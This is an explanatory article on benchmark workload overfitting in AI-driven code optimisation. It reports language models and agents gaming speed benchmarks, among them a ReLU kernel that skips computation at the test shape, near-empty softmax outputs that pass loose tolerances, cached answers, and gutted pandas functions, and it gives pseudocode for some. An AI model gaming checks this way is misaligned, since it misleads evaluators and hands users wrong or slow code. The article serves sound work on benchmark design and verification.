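# Benchmark workload overfitting when optimising code for measured speed

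## What is benchmark workload overfitting?

Benchmark workload overfitting occurs when a change makes a program faster on a benchmark's inputs but the gain does not carry over to the inputs it receives in real use. A workload is the inputs a program runs on, including their sizes, values, order and frequency. Engineers can't time a program on every input its users will give it, so they time it on a small workload and assume the result holds more widely. It often does, but not when the speedup depends on a property that the benchmark's inputs have and other inputs lack, such as all the numbers being positive or every array having the same length.

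A program's deployment distribution is the mix of inputs it receives in use. People who tune software by hand have long had to worry that the benchmark's inputs differ from this mix. The worry has grown because language models now rewrite code for speed, often by producing several versions and keeping the fastest correct one. Such a search is likely to find any dependence on the benchmark's inputs that improves measured speed.

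### How a benchmark times code

A speed benchmark needs a workload, a baseline and a harness. The baseline is the code whose running time new code is compared against. The harness is the program that runs, checks and times the code that people or models submit. The result is a speedup, which is the baseline's running time divided by the new code's running time on the same workload. A speedup of 2 means the new code takes half as long, and a speedup below 1 means it is slower.

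*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) sets out a protocol that many later benchmarks adapt. It contains 250 tasks, each a short program in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library. A language model has to write a faster replacement for each program, usually with its own kernels (small, heavily used routines that here run on a graphics processor, or GPU). Each task comes with a function that generates its inputs. One task multiplies a 256 × 131,072 matrix by a 131,072 × 256 matrix. The numbers in the matrices are random, but their dimensions, which programmers call the shape, never change.

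The harness first checks correctness by running the PyTorch reference and the replacement on five random inputs of the fixed shape and comparing their outputs, with some allowance for rounding. It then times both. For each, it makes three uncounted warm-up runs and takes the mean of the next 100. It divides the reference's mean time by the replacement's. Across the 100 runs, the standard deviation stayed below 3% of the mean.

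Ouyang and colleagues defended using only five random inputs with an experiment on 100 generated kernels. Every kernel that ran and returned an output of the right shape either passed on all inputs or failed on all of them, whether it was tested on 5 or 100. This is decent evidence that testing 100 random inputs adds little to testing five, but the experiment didn't test inputs that the input generator never produces, which are the ones that matter for workload overfitting.

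In *KernelBench v0.1*, Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab reports that dozens of the original KernelBench problems finished in microseconds on an Nvidia H100 GPU, so the fixed time needed to launch a kernel could far exceed the time spent on computation. The lab has since enlarged the arrays. This raised the running time of its task for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. A speedup on the larger task reflects the kernel's computation rather than mostly launch time.

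### Speedup on the benchmark and speedup in use

Write B for the benchmark workload and D for the deployment distribution. There are then two speedups:

S_B = T_old(B) / T_new(B)

S_D = T_old(D) / T_new(D)

T_old(D) and T_new(D) are the total times the old and new code take to handle the same representative stretch of real use. Workload overfitting is the gap between S_B, which the benchmark reports, and S_D, which users get.

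To see where the gap comes from, divide the inputs met in deployment into classes. Let w_i be the share of the old running time that the program spent on class i, and s_i the speedup on that class. The new code needs w_i/s_i of the old total for each class, so

S_D = 1 / (w_1/s_1 + w_2/s_2 + … + w_n/s_n)

The weights are shares of running time, not of calls: a class that makes up half the calls but finishes instantly hardly counts.

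Suppose that the benchmark holds only inputs of class A. In deployment the old code spends 20% of its time on A and 80% on class B inputs, which the benchmark leaves out. The new code is 10 times faster on A and takes 5% longer on B. For every 100 seconds of old running time:

| Inputs | Old code | New code | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 20 s | 2 s | 10 |
| Class B | 80 s | 84 s | 0.95 |
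| Deployment | 100 s | 86 s | 1.16 |

So S_B = 10, while S_D = 1/(0.02 + 0.84), or about 1.16. Further work on A would barely help, because even if the new code handled class A in no time, S_B would be infinite but S_D would be only 100/84, or about 1.19. If A made up less than about 5% of the old running time in deployment, the same change would make the deployed program slower, while S_B would still be 10.

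This is Amdahl's law, which says that the share of time a part takes limits how much speeding it up can achieve. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) apply it to the operations inside a neural network. They calculate that a 1.235-times speedup on an operation that takes 3% of the running time improves the whole by 0.6%. The same arithmetic applies when the classes are inputs instead of operations.

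On this definition, whether code is overfitted depends on its deployment workload as well as on the code itself. If deployment consisted entirely of class A, the new code in the example would have S_D = 10 and would not be overfitted. Making code faster for some inputs by using facts that hold only for them is specialisation, which is ordinary engineering. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, in its post introducing *KernelBench*, says it tests only the specified shapes because the project wanted cheap specialised kernels and did not require general ones. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PERFOPT-Bench*, a benchmark in which AI agents speed up deliberately slow programs, conclude that the boundary between valid specialisation and a shortcut has to be drawn case by case, because the same optimisation can be valid on one workload and a shortcut on another. Knowing S_D would settle a given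 case, but a benchmark does not measure it.

### Wrong elsewhere and slow elsewhere

Code that fits its benchmark too closely can return wrong answers on other inputs, or it can return right answers everywhere but be fast only on the benchmark. These two failures have different remedies.

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines a standard test that draws every input number uniformly between 0 and 1, so none is negative. The model GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that returns its input unchanged if the input's shape matches the test's, which is correct only when no number is negative. The kernel passed and scored a speedup of 374. Zhang and colleagues caught the error by multiplying the test inputs by −1.

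A better correctness test can, in principle, catch any code of this sort if the test includes the right inputs. *RESOLVE* (2026), a system for validating GPU kernels, uses ten families of input distributions because uniform random data can miss code branches and corner cases of floating-point arithmetic. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) describes a normalisation kernel that returns "not a number" when its input contains the ordinary value one million. The paper's verifier rejects nearly 1,500 kernels that pass the original KernelBench check.

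Correctness tests cannot catch code that is fast on a benchmark but slow on other workloads, because its answers are still right. Finding the problem requires timing the code on those other workloads. For example, solvers for logical satisfiability decide whether any assignment of true and false makes a formula true, and they have many parameters that affect how long the search takes. *The Configurable SAT Solver Challenge (CSSC)* (2015) describes a case in which an automatic tuner adjusted the solver Clasp to one family of problems. On new problems from the same family, the tuned solver ran out of time on 93, while Clasp with its default settings ran out of time on 87. The difference is small, and too short a tuning run could also explain it, but the paper's comparison of training and test scores suggests that gains on the training problems did not reliably carry over to new ones.

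A hidden test suite that checks only answers can therefore miss code that is fast only on the benchmark's workload. KernelBench-Verified requires a kernel to be correct on four versions of the input but measures its speed only on the original, so a kernel that was correct on all four and fast only on the original would keep its full score. Zhang and colleagues also keep the input shape fixed, because they consider specialising to a shape legitimate. The ReLU kernel gives wrong answers for negative numbers at the tested shape, but at any other shape it falls back on a correct routine and loses its speed gain. Tests that used other shapes and checked only the answers would have passed it.

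Cui and colleagues draw the same conclusion for their own benchmark, where passing the hidden tests is not enough to earn a score. The optimisation should also keep a similar speed benefit when equivalent instances replace the benchmark's contents.

### Why a speed score invites it

In statistics, a model overfits when it fits chance patterns in its training data and so predicts new data badly. Researchers who build automatic tuners have long recognised a similar problem in their own work. *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (2017) uses "over-tuning" for parameter settings that do well on the training task but fail to generalise, and recommends testing on separate instances, as statisticians do.

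The likeness can mislead if timed runs are counted as the sample. Each KernelBench task times code at one input shape, so the sample contains only one shape, even if the code is run a hundred times. More runs reduce the error in the mean running time at that shape but give no information about other shapes.

Fresh random inputs do not always help either, since they come from the same generator. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) describes a search task in which AI agents could read the code that produced the example inputs. That code always placed the only match in one stretch of the array, although the task did not require this. Twelve of the agents' final answers searched that stretch first, so they were correct on every input the visible generator could produce but failed whenever a match came earlier. A different generator, hidden from the agents, exposed the error,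 which more inputs from the visible generator would not have done. The problem is more like sampling from the wrong population than fitting noise in a small sample.

Tuning can overfit to the conditions of measurement as well as to the inputs. *ParamILS* (2014), which presents an automatic tuner, describes an experiment in which the settings found under a limit of 300 seconds per problem worked well on new problems but lost their advantage when the limit rose to 3,600 seconds.

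Speed scores add another incentive to use tricks because a speedup has no upper limit, as Budanaz and colleagues note of their own score. A model that has reached 100% accuracy gains nothing from further tricks, but it can keep raising a speedup by reducing the running time in the denominator, and the surest way to do that is to do less work.

Doing less work is often a legitimate way to make code faster. One KernelBench task multiplies a diagonal matrix by an ordinary one. The PyTorch reference builds the full diagonal matrix, which is nearly all zeros, and then does the full multiplication. Several models instead scaled each row of the ordinary matrix by the matching diagonal entry, which ran more than 12 times faster. This shortcut works for every input because it follows from a property of diagonal matrices, whereas the ReLU kernel's shortcut relied on a property of the test data. Timing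 does not distinguish the two, so only the correctness check can catch the second kind, and a kernel can skip any computation that the check's five inputs do not exercise and still pass.

Agarwal and colleagues found a softmax kernel that wrote only 0.3% of its output and still scored 283. Softmax turns each row of numbers into proportions that add up to one. The rows were so long that each correct value was about 0.0000025, far below the permitted error of 0.01, so an output of zeros would have passed. This is not strictly workload overfitting, because the kernel was wrong even on the benchmark's own inputs and passed only because the tolerance was loose. The incentive is the same, though, and it can have an effect without any training on the score, since this kernel came from ordinary sampling from a model. In *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates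 AI systems, removed KernelBench tasks whose outputs hardly vary with the random inputs, because a kernel could pass them by returning a stored answer.

Genuine improvements look modest next to such figures. The 22 kernels that passed full verification by Agarwal and colleagues had a median speedup of 1.235 and a maximum of about 3. Hardware also limits how fast real computation can run. By the Stanford lab's estimate, multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in a common 16-bit format on an Nvidia H100 GPU takes at least about 0.138 milliseconds, however good the code. Shortcuts that skip the computation are not bound by this limit. Anyone who ranks submissions by measured speed should therefore expect to find shortcuts at the top of the list, unless something has screened them out.

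### Four routes to a misleading speedup

Code can overfit to the values or sizes of a benchmark's inputs, to the state of the processor's cache, or to repeated calls.

- Values: the code contains a fast path, a branch that handles certain inputs by a quicker method, and the branch relies on something that the benchmark's numbers happen to share, as the ReLU kernel relied on the absence of negatives.
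- Sizes: the code suits the shape that the benchmark uses and is slower, or even wrong, at others, which is why *AutoKernel* (2026), a system that optimises GPU kernels automatically, tests them at awkward dimensions such as 1,023 and 4,097.
- Cache state: warm-up runs leave data in the processor's fast memory, so the timed runs start with a warm cache, whereas in real use the program may find the cache cold and have to wait for slower memory.
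- Repeated calls: the code stores a result and returns it when the same input comes again, as one answer in the tests by Budanaz and colleagues did to reach a speedup of 5,309 on fixed inputs, against 20 on new ones.

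## How does code come to depend on the values in the benchmark's inputs?

A benchmark's inputs usually come from a few lines of code that generate random numbers. These inputs always have properties that nobody intended as part of the task, and code that relies on one of them can skip work. The ReLU kernel from the previous section is a simple example.

The KernelBench task for ReLU generates an array of 4,096 × 393,216 numbers, about 1.6 billion in all. None is negative, so ReLU changes nothing, but a correct kernel still has to read every number and write every result. GPT-5.5's kernel does neither, hence its speedup of 374. In outline, the code that Zhang and colleagues print, and the check it had to pass, look like this:

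```
relu(x):
    if x has shape 4096 × 393216:
        return x                    # no computation at all
    else:
        return correct_relu(x)

check:
    repeat 5 times:
        x = random numbers from 0 to 1, shape 4096 × 393216
        require relu(x) = max(x, 0), within the tolerance
```

No array in the check contains a negative entry, so max(x, 0) = x and the kernel passes all five times by returning x. With a single entry changed to −0.5, the kernel returns −0.5 there instead of the correct output, 0.

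Zhang and colleagues call this deliberate because the branch tests for the benchmark's exact input shape and the other branch contains a working kernel. It's impossible to tell from code alone what produced it, but a branch that skips the computation for one shape is useless outside the benchmark, so an accident seems unlikely.

### What the guard tests

A fast path is safe if its guard tests the condition the fast path relies on. Here the guard would have to test that no number is negative, which means reading all 1.6 billion of them. ReLU does so little arithmetic that memory traffic sets its running time, and an ordinary kernel reads and writes each number once. Reading alone would take roughly half as long, so a guard that checked every sign would limit the speedup to about 2x, even on data with no negatives. The kernel's guard tests the shape instead, which takes almost no time but doesn't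 show whether any number is negative.

*SWE-FFICIENCY* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes an edit that depends on input values safely. The paper's benchmark asks AI agents to speed up widely used Python libraries. In pandas, a library for working with tables, Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a fast path for comparisons whose results contain no missing values, with a guard that tests for missing values directly. The edit made the benchmark's script 2.3 times faster, while a human expert's edit, which avoided a slow data conversion, made it 20.5 times faster. Ma and colleagues found that agents often added caches and early exits that help when a condition holds, where experts reduced the time taken to handle each element.

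Code can also depend on the range of the inputs without a guard to check it. Softmax kernels normally subtract the largest input before taking exponentials, because the exponential of a large number overflows. *Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a kernel without this subtraction still works correctly on KernelBench's inputs, because they are below 1 and their exponentials cannot overflow.

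GPT-5.5 wrote something similar for a task that includes group normalisation, which requires a variance. Its kernel computed the variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. This formula needs only one pass over the data, but it loses precision when the two terms are nearly equal. The error stayed below 0.0001 on the standard inputs, but rose to 0.236 when Zhang and colleagues tripled the inputs and to 0.089 when they divided them by 100. They treat this as ordinary numerical carelessness and say that models keep producing the formula because it needs fewer passes. Nothing suggests that the model looked for a weakness in the test data, but its kernel's accuracy still depends on those data.

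### Answers that come out right on average

Random inputs also have statistical properties that make some wrong calculations give nearly correct results. Zhang and colleagues found several such calculations in kernels that passed even their tests with rescaled and negated inputs.

One task computes hinge loss, which compares a classifier's predictions with targets of +1 or −1. Each element contributes 1 minus the product of its prediction and target, or zero if that is negative, and the loss is the mean. The predictions form a 32,768 × 32,768 array, and PyTorch pairs each of the 32,768 targets with a column. A kernel by Kimi K2.6 wrongly paired each target with a row, but it passed the correctness check and scored a speedup of 8.3. It passed because the predictions are independent random numbers. Every row and column has an average very close to 0.5, so pairing targets with rows instead of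 columns barely changes the loss. On the standard inputs, the correct and incorrect losses typically differ by about 0.00001, and the check allowed a difference of 0.001.

In a two-by-two example with predictions of 1 in the first column and 0 in the second, and targets of +1 and −1, the correct loss is 0.5 but the kernel's method gives 1. A trained classifier's predictions do correlate with the targets, so the kernel would compute the wrong loss in the situation hinge loss is meant for. Zhang and colleagues class it as an exploit, although it could as easily be an indexing mistake that the test data did not expose. Using the correct index would add little running time, and much of the speedup probably comes from never storing a huge intermediate array, which a correct kernel can also avoid.

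In a NetVLAD kernel, Gemini 3 Flash replaced a calculation with a constant. NetVLAD, a neural network component that summarises features by cluster, scales each cluster's vector to length 1, joins the vectors and scales the result to length 1 again. Joining 32 vectors of length 1 always gives a vector of length √32, so the kernel divided by √32 instead of calculating the length. This is exact when no cluster is empty, which was always true of the benchmark's random inputs. An empty cluster contributes a vector of zeros, which makes the true length less than √32. The kernel's output is then too small, by 1.6% with one cluster empty and by 29% with half of them empty.

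A kernel written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 relied on the test sequence being long. The task runs an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence step by step while carrying a state forward. The reference code starts from a random state, but the kernel started from zeros. After 512 steps, the effect of the starting state was smaller than the permitted error. The change increased speed by only 2%, and on a short sequence the kernel's output would differ noticeably from the reference.

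The nearly empty softmax output in the previous section passed because the tolerance was loose, and the input values hardly mattered. Agarwal and colleagues found another kernel for the same task that applied softmax separately to blocks of 1,024 numbers instead of to whole rows of 393,216. Each row of its output added up to 384 rather than 1, but each number was still about 0.001, well within the permitted error. The kernel scored 1.741, and for two days they thought it was their best result. Du and colleagues measured how the errors this check can miss grow with the size of the softmax. Over 64 numbers, it can miss a relative error of 39%, and over 393,216, it can miss an error 2,500 times as large as the correct answer.

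### A shortcut that stays correct

GPT-5.5's kernel for cumulative products also depends on the input values, but it fails differently from these cases. Each output is the product of all the numbers so far in a row of 32,768. When the numbers are uniform between 0 and 1, the product shrinks by a factor of about 0.37 per step on average, and within about 150 steps it is too small for the number format, so it becomes exactly zero. The kernel fills the output with zeros beforehand and stops computing a row once its product reaches zero. It scored 4.3.

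Zhang and colleagues count this among the exploits and write that long runs of values above 1 would break the assumption behind it. They are right about the assumption, but the output would still be correct. The kernel stops only at an exact zero, and zero times any finite number is zero, so the output can be wrong only if an infinity or a "not a number" value comes later in the row. The kernel's speed does depend on the data. On a row of values close to 1, the product never reaches zero, and the kernel has to go through all 32,768 steps one after another. A correctness test cannot detect this slowdown with any choice of finite inputs.

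Some shortcuts hold for every input and so involve no overfitting. One KernelBench task reduces each row to its maximum and then subtracts the mean of that single number, so the result and everything computed from it are zero. GPT-5.5 returned zeros on this task and on two others with the same flaw, for speedups of 34, 71 and 235. Zhang and colleagues removed the three tasks because the tasks themselves are flawed and no change of input could expose the shortcut.

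### Skipping the work of a data structure

Outside numerical kernels, code often comes to depend on how the benchmark uses the program. The pandas function groupby.apply splits a table into groups, runs the user's function on each group and joins the results. Ma and colleagues saw agents modify it to return the input table unchanged. That is correct only if the user's function leaves every group as it was.

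Such an edit can look good because SWE-fficiency gives the agent the script whose running time counts, but uses the library's separate unit tests to check whether the edit is correct. Removing the work speeds up the script, which can still run to the end. Other agents replaced a basic NumPy function, np.arange, for a whole module. The timing script still ran with both edits, but they broke unrelated code that calls the same functions. Less drastic patches hard-coded the script's array shapes, data types or index structures, and Ma and colleagues judge that these speedups would disappear if the input changed slightly.

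A program can also calculate what it was supposed to store. After auditing suspicious speedups in PERFOPT-Bench, Cui and colleagues drew up rules for its task descriptions. One says that dictFind, the function that looks up a key in a dictionary, must return values that the program actually inserted and must not derive them from the keys. Suppose that a benchmark stores the value 17 under the key "item:17", and does the same for every other number. The function then needs no dictionary:

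```
dictFind(key):
    return the number after "item:"
```

This gives the right answer for every key that the benchmark stored and that still holds its first value. It fails if a program looks up a missing key, changes a value or names its keys differently. A related rule requires listNext to step through a list one element at a time, so an optimisation can't merge elements to let a traversal skip most of them. The rules also forbid hard-coding key formats or call orders, and intercepting the standard text functions to observe the benchmark's behaviour.

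Code can rely on call order and still return correct answers. If a benchmark always looks up keys in the order it inserted them, a dictionary can try the next stored item first, compare its key and do a full search if the key doesn't match. This version is correct for any order, but loses its speed advantage when the order changes. Without the comparison, it would also return wrong answers when the order changes. The rules are evidence of what Cui and colleagues thought they had to exclude, not a record of what each agent did, though their audit did find agents synthesising answers on a sparse-matrix task.

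### Where the code gets its facts

In most of these cases, the code relied on a fact that the model or agent could read directly or work out from the material it had.

| Code | Fact it relies on | Where the fact was visible | On other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU returns its input | No number is negative | Prompt | Wrong |
| Hinge loss pairs targets with rows | Predictions are unrelated to targets | Prompt | Wrong |
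| NetVLAD divides by √32 | No cluster is empty | Prompt, in part | Wrong |
| LSTM starts from zeros | The sequence is long | Prompt | Wrong |
| Cumulative product stops at zero | The product soon vanishes | Prompt | Slow |
| groupby.apply returns its table | The timed script still runs | Timed script | Wrong |
| dictFind computes the value | Values follow from keys | Benchmark source | Wrong |
| Search starts in one stretch | The only match lies there | Generator source | Wrong |

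The last row is the search task by Budanaz and colleagues, in which agents could read the code that placed the match. KernelBench reveals almost as much, because its standard prompt contains the function that generates the inputs and so shows their shape and distribution.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether this matters by removing the input generator and the exact dimensions from the prompts for the hinge loss, cumulative product, NetVLAD and LSTM tasks. They kept a description of what each dimension means and had the kernels written again. None of the four shortcuts reappeared. That fits the idea that the prompt supplied the facts behind the shortcuts, but four tasks are few, and a fresh attempt with the old prompt might also have avoided them. The idea explains the hinge loss kernel least well, since a model can confuse rows with columns without any information about the distribution.

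Code can also come to depend on the test inputs even when they are hidden from the model that writes it. A search that generates many versions of a program and keeps the fastest one that passes can keep a version that relies on those inputs.

### Why correctness tests miss these shortcuts

Suppose that a shortcut gives the right answer on some set of inputs, and that the test generator produces an input outside the set with probability q. Then n independent tests catch the shortcut with probability

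1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is 1%, 300 tests will catch it about 95% of the time, but no number of tests will catch it if q is zero. For the ReLU kernel, q is zero despite the large amount of test data. KernelBench's five test arrays hold about 8 billion numbers in total, and none are negative. If even one number in a million had been negative, a single array would have contained about 1,600 negative numbers, and the kernel would almost certainly have failed. Du and colleagues note that changing the seed, the number that determines which random inputs the generator produces, does not help either.

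The timed inputs come from the same generator as the test inputs, so a kernel that relies on a property of those inputs to skip work during timing can skip the same work during the correctness check and still pass. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) finds the same design across this family of benchmarks, which compare a small sample of outputs at one fixed shape, usually in one number format.

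Du and colleagues measured how much such a check misses by planting faults in correct kernels for 188 KernelBench tasks. They kept the 7,384 faults that gave a wrong answer on at least one valid input they found. KernelBench's check missed 16.9% of these. It missed 8.7% of simple arithmetic faults, such as a plus turned into a minus, and 78.6% of numerical precision faults, such as summing in a format with too few digits. The faults were generated by fixed rules, so these figures measure how well the check catches faults, not how often models write faulty code.

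Testing on different values exposes a shortcut only if the new values lack the property it depends on. Multiplying every input by −1 exposes the ReLU kernel. It doesn't expose the hinge loss kernel, because independent random numbers stay independent when their sign or scale changes, or the LSTM kernel, because the sequence length stays the same. Du and colleagues found that the four input versions used by Zhang and colleagues raised the share of planted faults detected by 4.0 percentage points, while the stricter tolerance in the same benchmark added 4.5. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, however, attributes the weakness of the standard check mainly to what it tests and only secondarily to its tolerance. The two results are compatible, because the four versions only rescale or negate the same random numbers. Other inputs, such as arrays containing infinities, could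 expose faults that these versions miss.

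## When is tuning code to particular input sizes sound engineering, and when is it overfitting?

Fast code often depends on knowing how large its inputs are. A program can check an array's size in almost no time, unlike the signs of 1.6 billion numbers, and in use it may receive arrays of the same few sizes for months. A kernel tuned to a benchmark's shape can therefore be what its users need, but it can also slow down or return wrong answers on arrays of other sizes.

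### How size affects speed

Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix gives an M × N result. A GPU kernel usually divides this result into rectangular tiles and assigns each tile to a group of threads, which loads the data it needs into fast memory and reuses it. Larger tiles allow more reuse of each loaded value, but there are fewer of them to distribute among the GPU's processors.

In *CUDA-L2*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write separate matrix multiplication kernels for 1,000 combinations of M, N and K on an Nvidia A100 GPU. For M = 8,192, N = 512 and K = 2,048, the kernel used tiles 160 rows high. Since 8,192 is not a multiple of 160, the kernel adds 128 rows of zeros, which increases the work by 1.6%. It still ran 15.2% faster than Nvidia's tuned library. With the more usual 128-row tiles, it was 0.4% faster than the library, and with 256-row tiles it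 was 15.7% slower.

Simple arithmetic suggests why. An A100 has 108 processors. Suppose each handles one tile at a time and tiles are 128 columns wide, so four span the width of the result. The GPU then processes up to 108 tiles per round, and each round takes time proportional to the tile's height.

| Tile height | Tiles | Rounds | Rounds × height | Measured speed against the library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
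| 128 | 256 | 3 | 384 | +0.4% |
| 160 | 208 | 2 | 320 | +15.2% |
| 256 | 128 | 2 | 512 | −15.7% |

Real scheduling is more complicated, but the estimate puts the three heights in the right order. That order can easily change with M. At M = 6,912, by the same estimate, tiles of 128 rows would fill exactly two rounds, and tiles of 160 rows would take 25% longer. The 160-row kernel would be slower only because it was tuned for a different M.

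Fixing the input size can also make loops faster. If the number of repetitions is fixed at compile time, the compiler can unroll the loop, writing out every repetition in sequence. This removes the test at the end of each repetition and helps the compiler keep intermediate values in registers, the fastest storage on the chip. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a GPT-5.5 kernel that merges several operations on an image with 64 channels. Its loop has a fixed limit of 64, and the kernel runs 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. They argue that if the limit were known only at run time, the compiler could not fully unroll the loop and might have to move values to slower memory, losing much of the gain.

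Kernels also save time by loading four 32-bit numbers in one instruction, which works only if the address is a multiple of 16 bytes. Every row of an array starts at such an address if the rows hold 4,096 numbers, but three rows in four do not if they hold 4,097. A kernel that uses these loads on every row will then stop with an error, and one that handles the misaligned rows correctly has to load at least some numbers one at a time. This is one reason to test at awkward dimensions, as AutoKernel does.

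Each kernel launch also has a fixed overhead, regardless of input size. The ReLU task in the original KernelBench took 13 microseconds. Suppose that 10 of these were overhead and 3 were computation. Doubling the speed of the computation would give a speedup of 13/11.5, or 1.13, while halving the overhead would give 13/8, or 1.63. On the enlarged version of the task, which takes 6,970 microseconds, doubling the speed of the computation would give a speedup of almost 2, while halving the overhead would make no noticeable difference. A kernel that is faster than another on a small array can therefore be slower on a large one.

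An array's size determines whether it fits in the cache. The processors on an Nvidia H100 share 50 megabytes of cache. A 2,048 × 2,048 array of 32-bit numbers occupies 17 megabytes, and an 8,192 × 8,192 array occupies 268 megabytes. A kernel that reads its input twice can read the smaller array from the cache the second time, but must fetch most of the larger one from slow memory again.

### One shape per task

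KernelBench fixes one shape for each task, so the choice of shape largely determines which of these effects the score reflects. In version 0.1, Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab aimed for running times between 1 and 15 milliseconds on an H100, so that launch overhead would be negligible but the benchmark would still run quickly. The lab enlarged the quick tasks and shrank those that took longer than 15 milliseconds. Multiplying two square matrices went from 0.347 to 3.81 milliseconds, and summing an array went from 0.0148 to 5.41. The lab also added a function that draws inputs from several random distributions, but the tasks don't use it by default and it doesn't change the inputs' shapes.

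The new sizes make it easier to distinguish a well-written kernel from a naive one, but they also replace one workload with another. A program that applies ReLU to many small arrays incurs the launch overhead each time, yet reducing that overhead barely improves a kernel's score in version 0.1. Larger arrays make the benchmark more representative only if its users' arrays are also large.

### The dispute over fixed shapes

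Zhang and colleagues rescale and negate KernelBench's inputs but deliberately leave their shapes unchanged. They argue that specialising to a shape is the main reason hand-written kernels beat general libraries. Thread counts, memory allocation, tile sizes and vector loads all depend on dimensions, so timing a kernel at other shapes would measure its robustness rather than the quality of the optimisation.

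Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, take the opposite view. They consider a benchmark with one input configuration per task unsuitable for finding general-purpose kernels, because production code has to handle inputs of varied shapes. Their benchmark, robust-kbench, checks each kernel's output under several configurations. One task computes the gradients of a linear layer, a basic component of neural networks. The configuration used for timing has 128 input features and 10 outputs, and its weights take up about 5 kilobytes. The correctness checks also include a layer with 4,096 of each, whose weights take up 67 megabytes. That is more than the H100's whole shared cache can hold, so a design that suits one layer is unlikely to suit the other.

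Even robust-kbench times kernels at only one configuration while a search is improving them. When Lange and colleagues later timed kernels at shapes the search had not used, those for layer normalisation and for a small linear layer followed by ReLU lost some of their advantage. A kernel for a block of ResNet, an image-recognition network, kept its advantage. Lange and colleagues suggest that the search may have used patterns specific to the simpler tasks. Alternatively, more of the gain in a complex block may come from merging several operations, which helps at many sizes. Three tasks are too few to tell which explanation is right, but they show that a kernel can pass correctness tests at several sizes and still have a speedup that depends on one size.

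The gains from tuning to an input shape also depended on the GPU. The ResNet kernel was 2.49 times as fast as PyTorch on the H100 used for tuning but only 1.34 times as fast on an RTX 4090. On the H100, a kernel for the backward pass of max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each patch of an image, was 1.14 times as fast as the code it replaced, but on an A6000 it was only 0.77 times as fast.

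The two groups disagree partly about what a speed benchmark is for. Testing on a fixed input shape is a reasonable way to measure how well a model can optimise a precisely specified task, but it cannot show that the resulting kernel is a better general replacement for PyTorch's.

Zhang and colleagues went further than this in the 64-channel case, where they accepted a kernel whose loop stops early if there are fewer than 64 channels but ignores any beyond 64, returning a wrong result without warning. Two language models serving as judges called this a hack, but Zhang and colleagues overruled them, arguing that fixed loop limits are standard practice in GPU programming. They also cleared a GPT-5.5 kernel for a vision transformer (a network that processes images as sequences of patches). This kernel adds up at most 128 products for each output. The benchmark sets the relevant dimension to 128,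 but the reference code's default is 512, and at that size the kernel would leave out three quarters of the terms.

The judges had a point, because performance is a good reason for a fixed loop limit but not for leaving out a check. The program could test the number of channels once, before launching the kernel, and use a general routine if there were more than 64. That would add only one comparison and keep the unrolled loop.

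### Tuning to many sizes

Libraries keep many kernels and choose one for each input size. Engineers can do the same for their own code. In an NVIDIA example, the nvMatmulHeuristics tool proposes eight configurations for one matrix multiplication problem, with estimated running times from 0.083 to 0.103 milliseconds. The engineer compiles all eight and keeps the fastest. This is not overfitting if the program has to solve that same problem.

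CUDA-L2 applies the idea to a grid of sizes. M, N and K each take ten values from 64 to 16,384, giving 1,000 combinations. Su and colleagues compared their kernels with a demanding baseline, an Nvidia library set to time up to 100 candidates for each size and keep the fastest. When run back to back, the new kernels were 11.4% faster on average and beat the baseline at 793 of the 1,000 sizes.

The speedup fell from about 1.4 times for the smallest matrices, such as 64 × 64 × 64, to about 1.0 once the product of the three dimensions exceeded 2^38, as it does when all three are 8,192. Su and colleagues explain that small multiplications leave much of the GPU idle, so better tiling and memory access can help, while large ones already keep its arithmetic units busy.

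This pattern matters because the 11.4% average gives every size equal weight, while a program's speedup depends on where it spends its running time. Large multiplications take far longer than small ones. If a program called all 1,000 sizes equally often, more than three quarters of its arithmetic would be in the range where the gain had almost vanished, and its overall speedup would be well below 11.4%. A program that mostly multiplied small matrices could do better than the average. Su and colleagues chose the grid to cover the layers of widely used language models such as Qwen and Llama, but the grid doesn't show how much time a program spends on each size.

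Sizes between the grid points are another problem. A matrix can be padded with zeros up to the next size that has a kernel. The answer remains correct, but if all three dimensions are 4,097, padding them to 8,192 takes about eight times as much arithmetic. An ordinary library kernel would almost certainly be faster. The tuned kernels therefore need a fallback, which helps even at the grid points. When Su and colleagues used whichever kernel was faster at each size, the new one or the library's, the average gain rose from 11.4% to 13.2%.

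Making a kernel for every size also costs money. Lange and colleagues report that optimising one kernel takes about $5 in model fees and under two hours on four GPUs. At that rate, 1,000 kernels would take about $5,000 and up to 2,000 hours on four GPUs. The expense is easy to justify for a size that a large service uses all day, but not for one it rarely uses.

### When a fast path pays

A short calculation shows how common a size has to be. Take the old code's running time in deployment as 1. The new code checks every input with a guard, which costs g. Inputs that pass took up a share p of the old running time and now run s times faster, so they take p/s. The other inputs go to the old code and still take 1 − p. The overall speedup is

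S = 1 / (g + p/s + 1 − p)

The new code is faster when the denominator is below 1, which means

p > g·s / (s − 1)

With a guard that costs 2% of the old running time and a fast path that is 10 times faster:

| Share of old running time on the fast path (p) | Overall speedup |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 |
| 0.3 | 1.33 |
| 0.1 | 1.08 |
| 0.022 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.98 |

A benchmark that contains only the chosen shape has p = 1 and measures a speedup of 8.3. In deployment the speedup could be anywhere in the table, so 8.3 isn't a good estimate of what users will get. With a fast guard, specialisation is still likely to be worthwhile even when p isn't known exactly, because the worst case is a loss of 2%.

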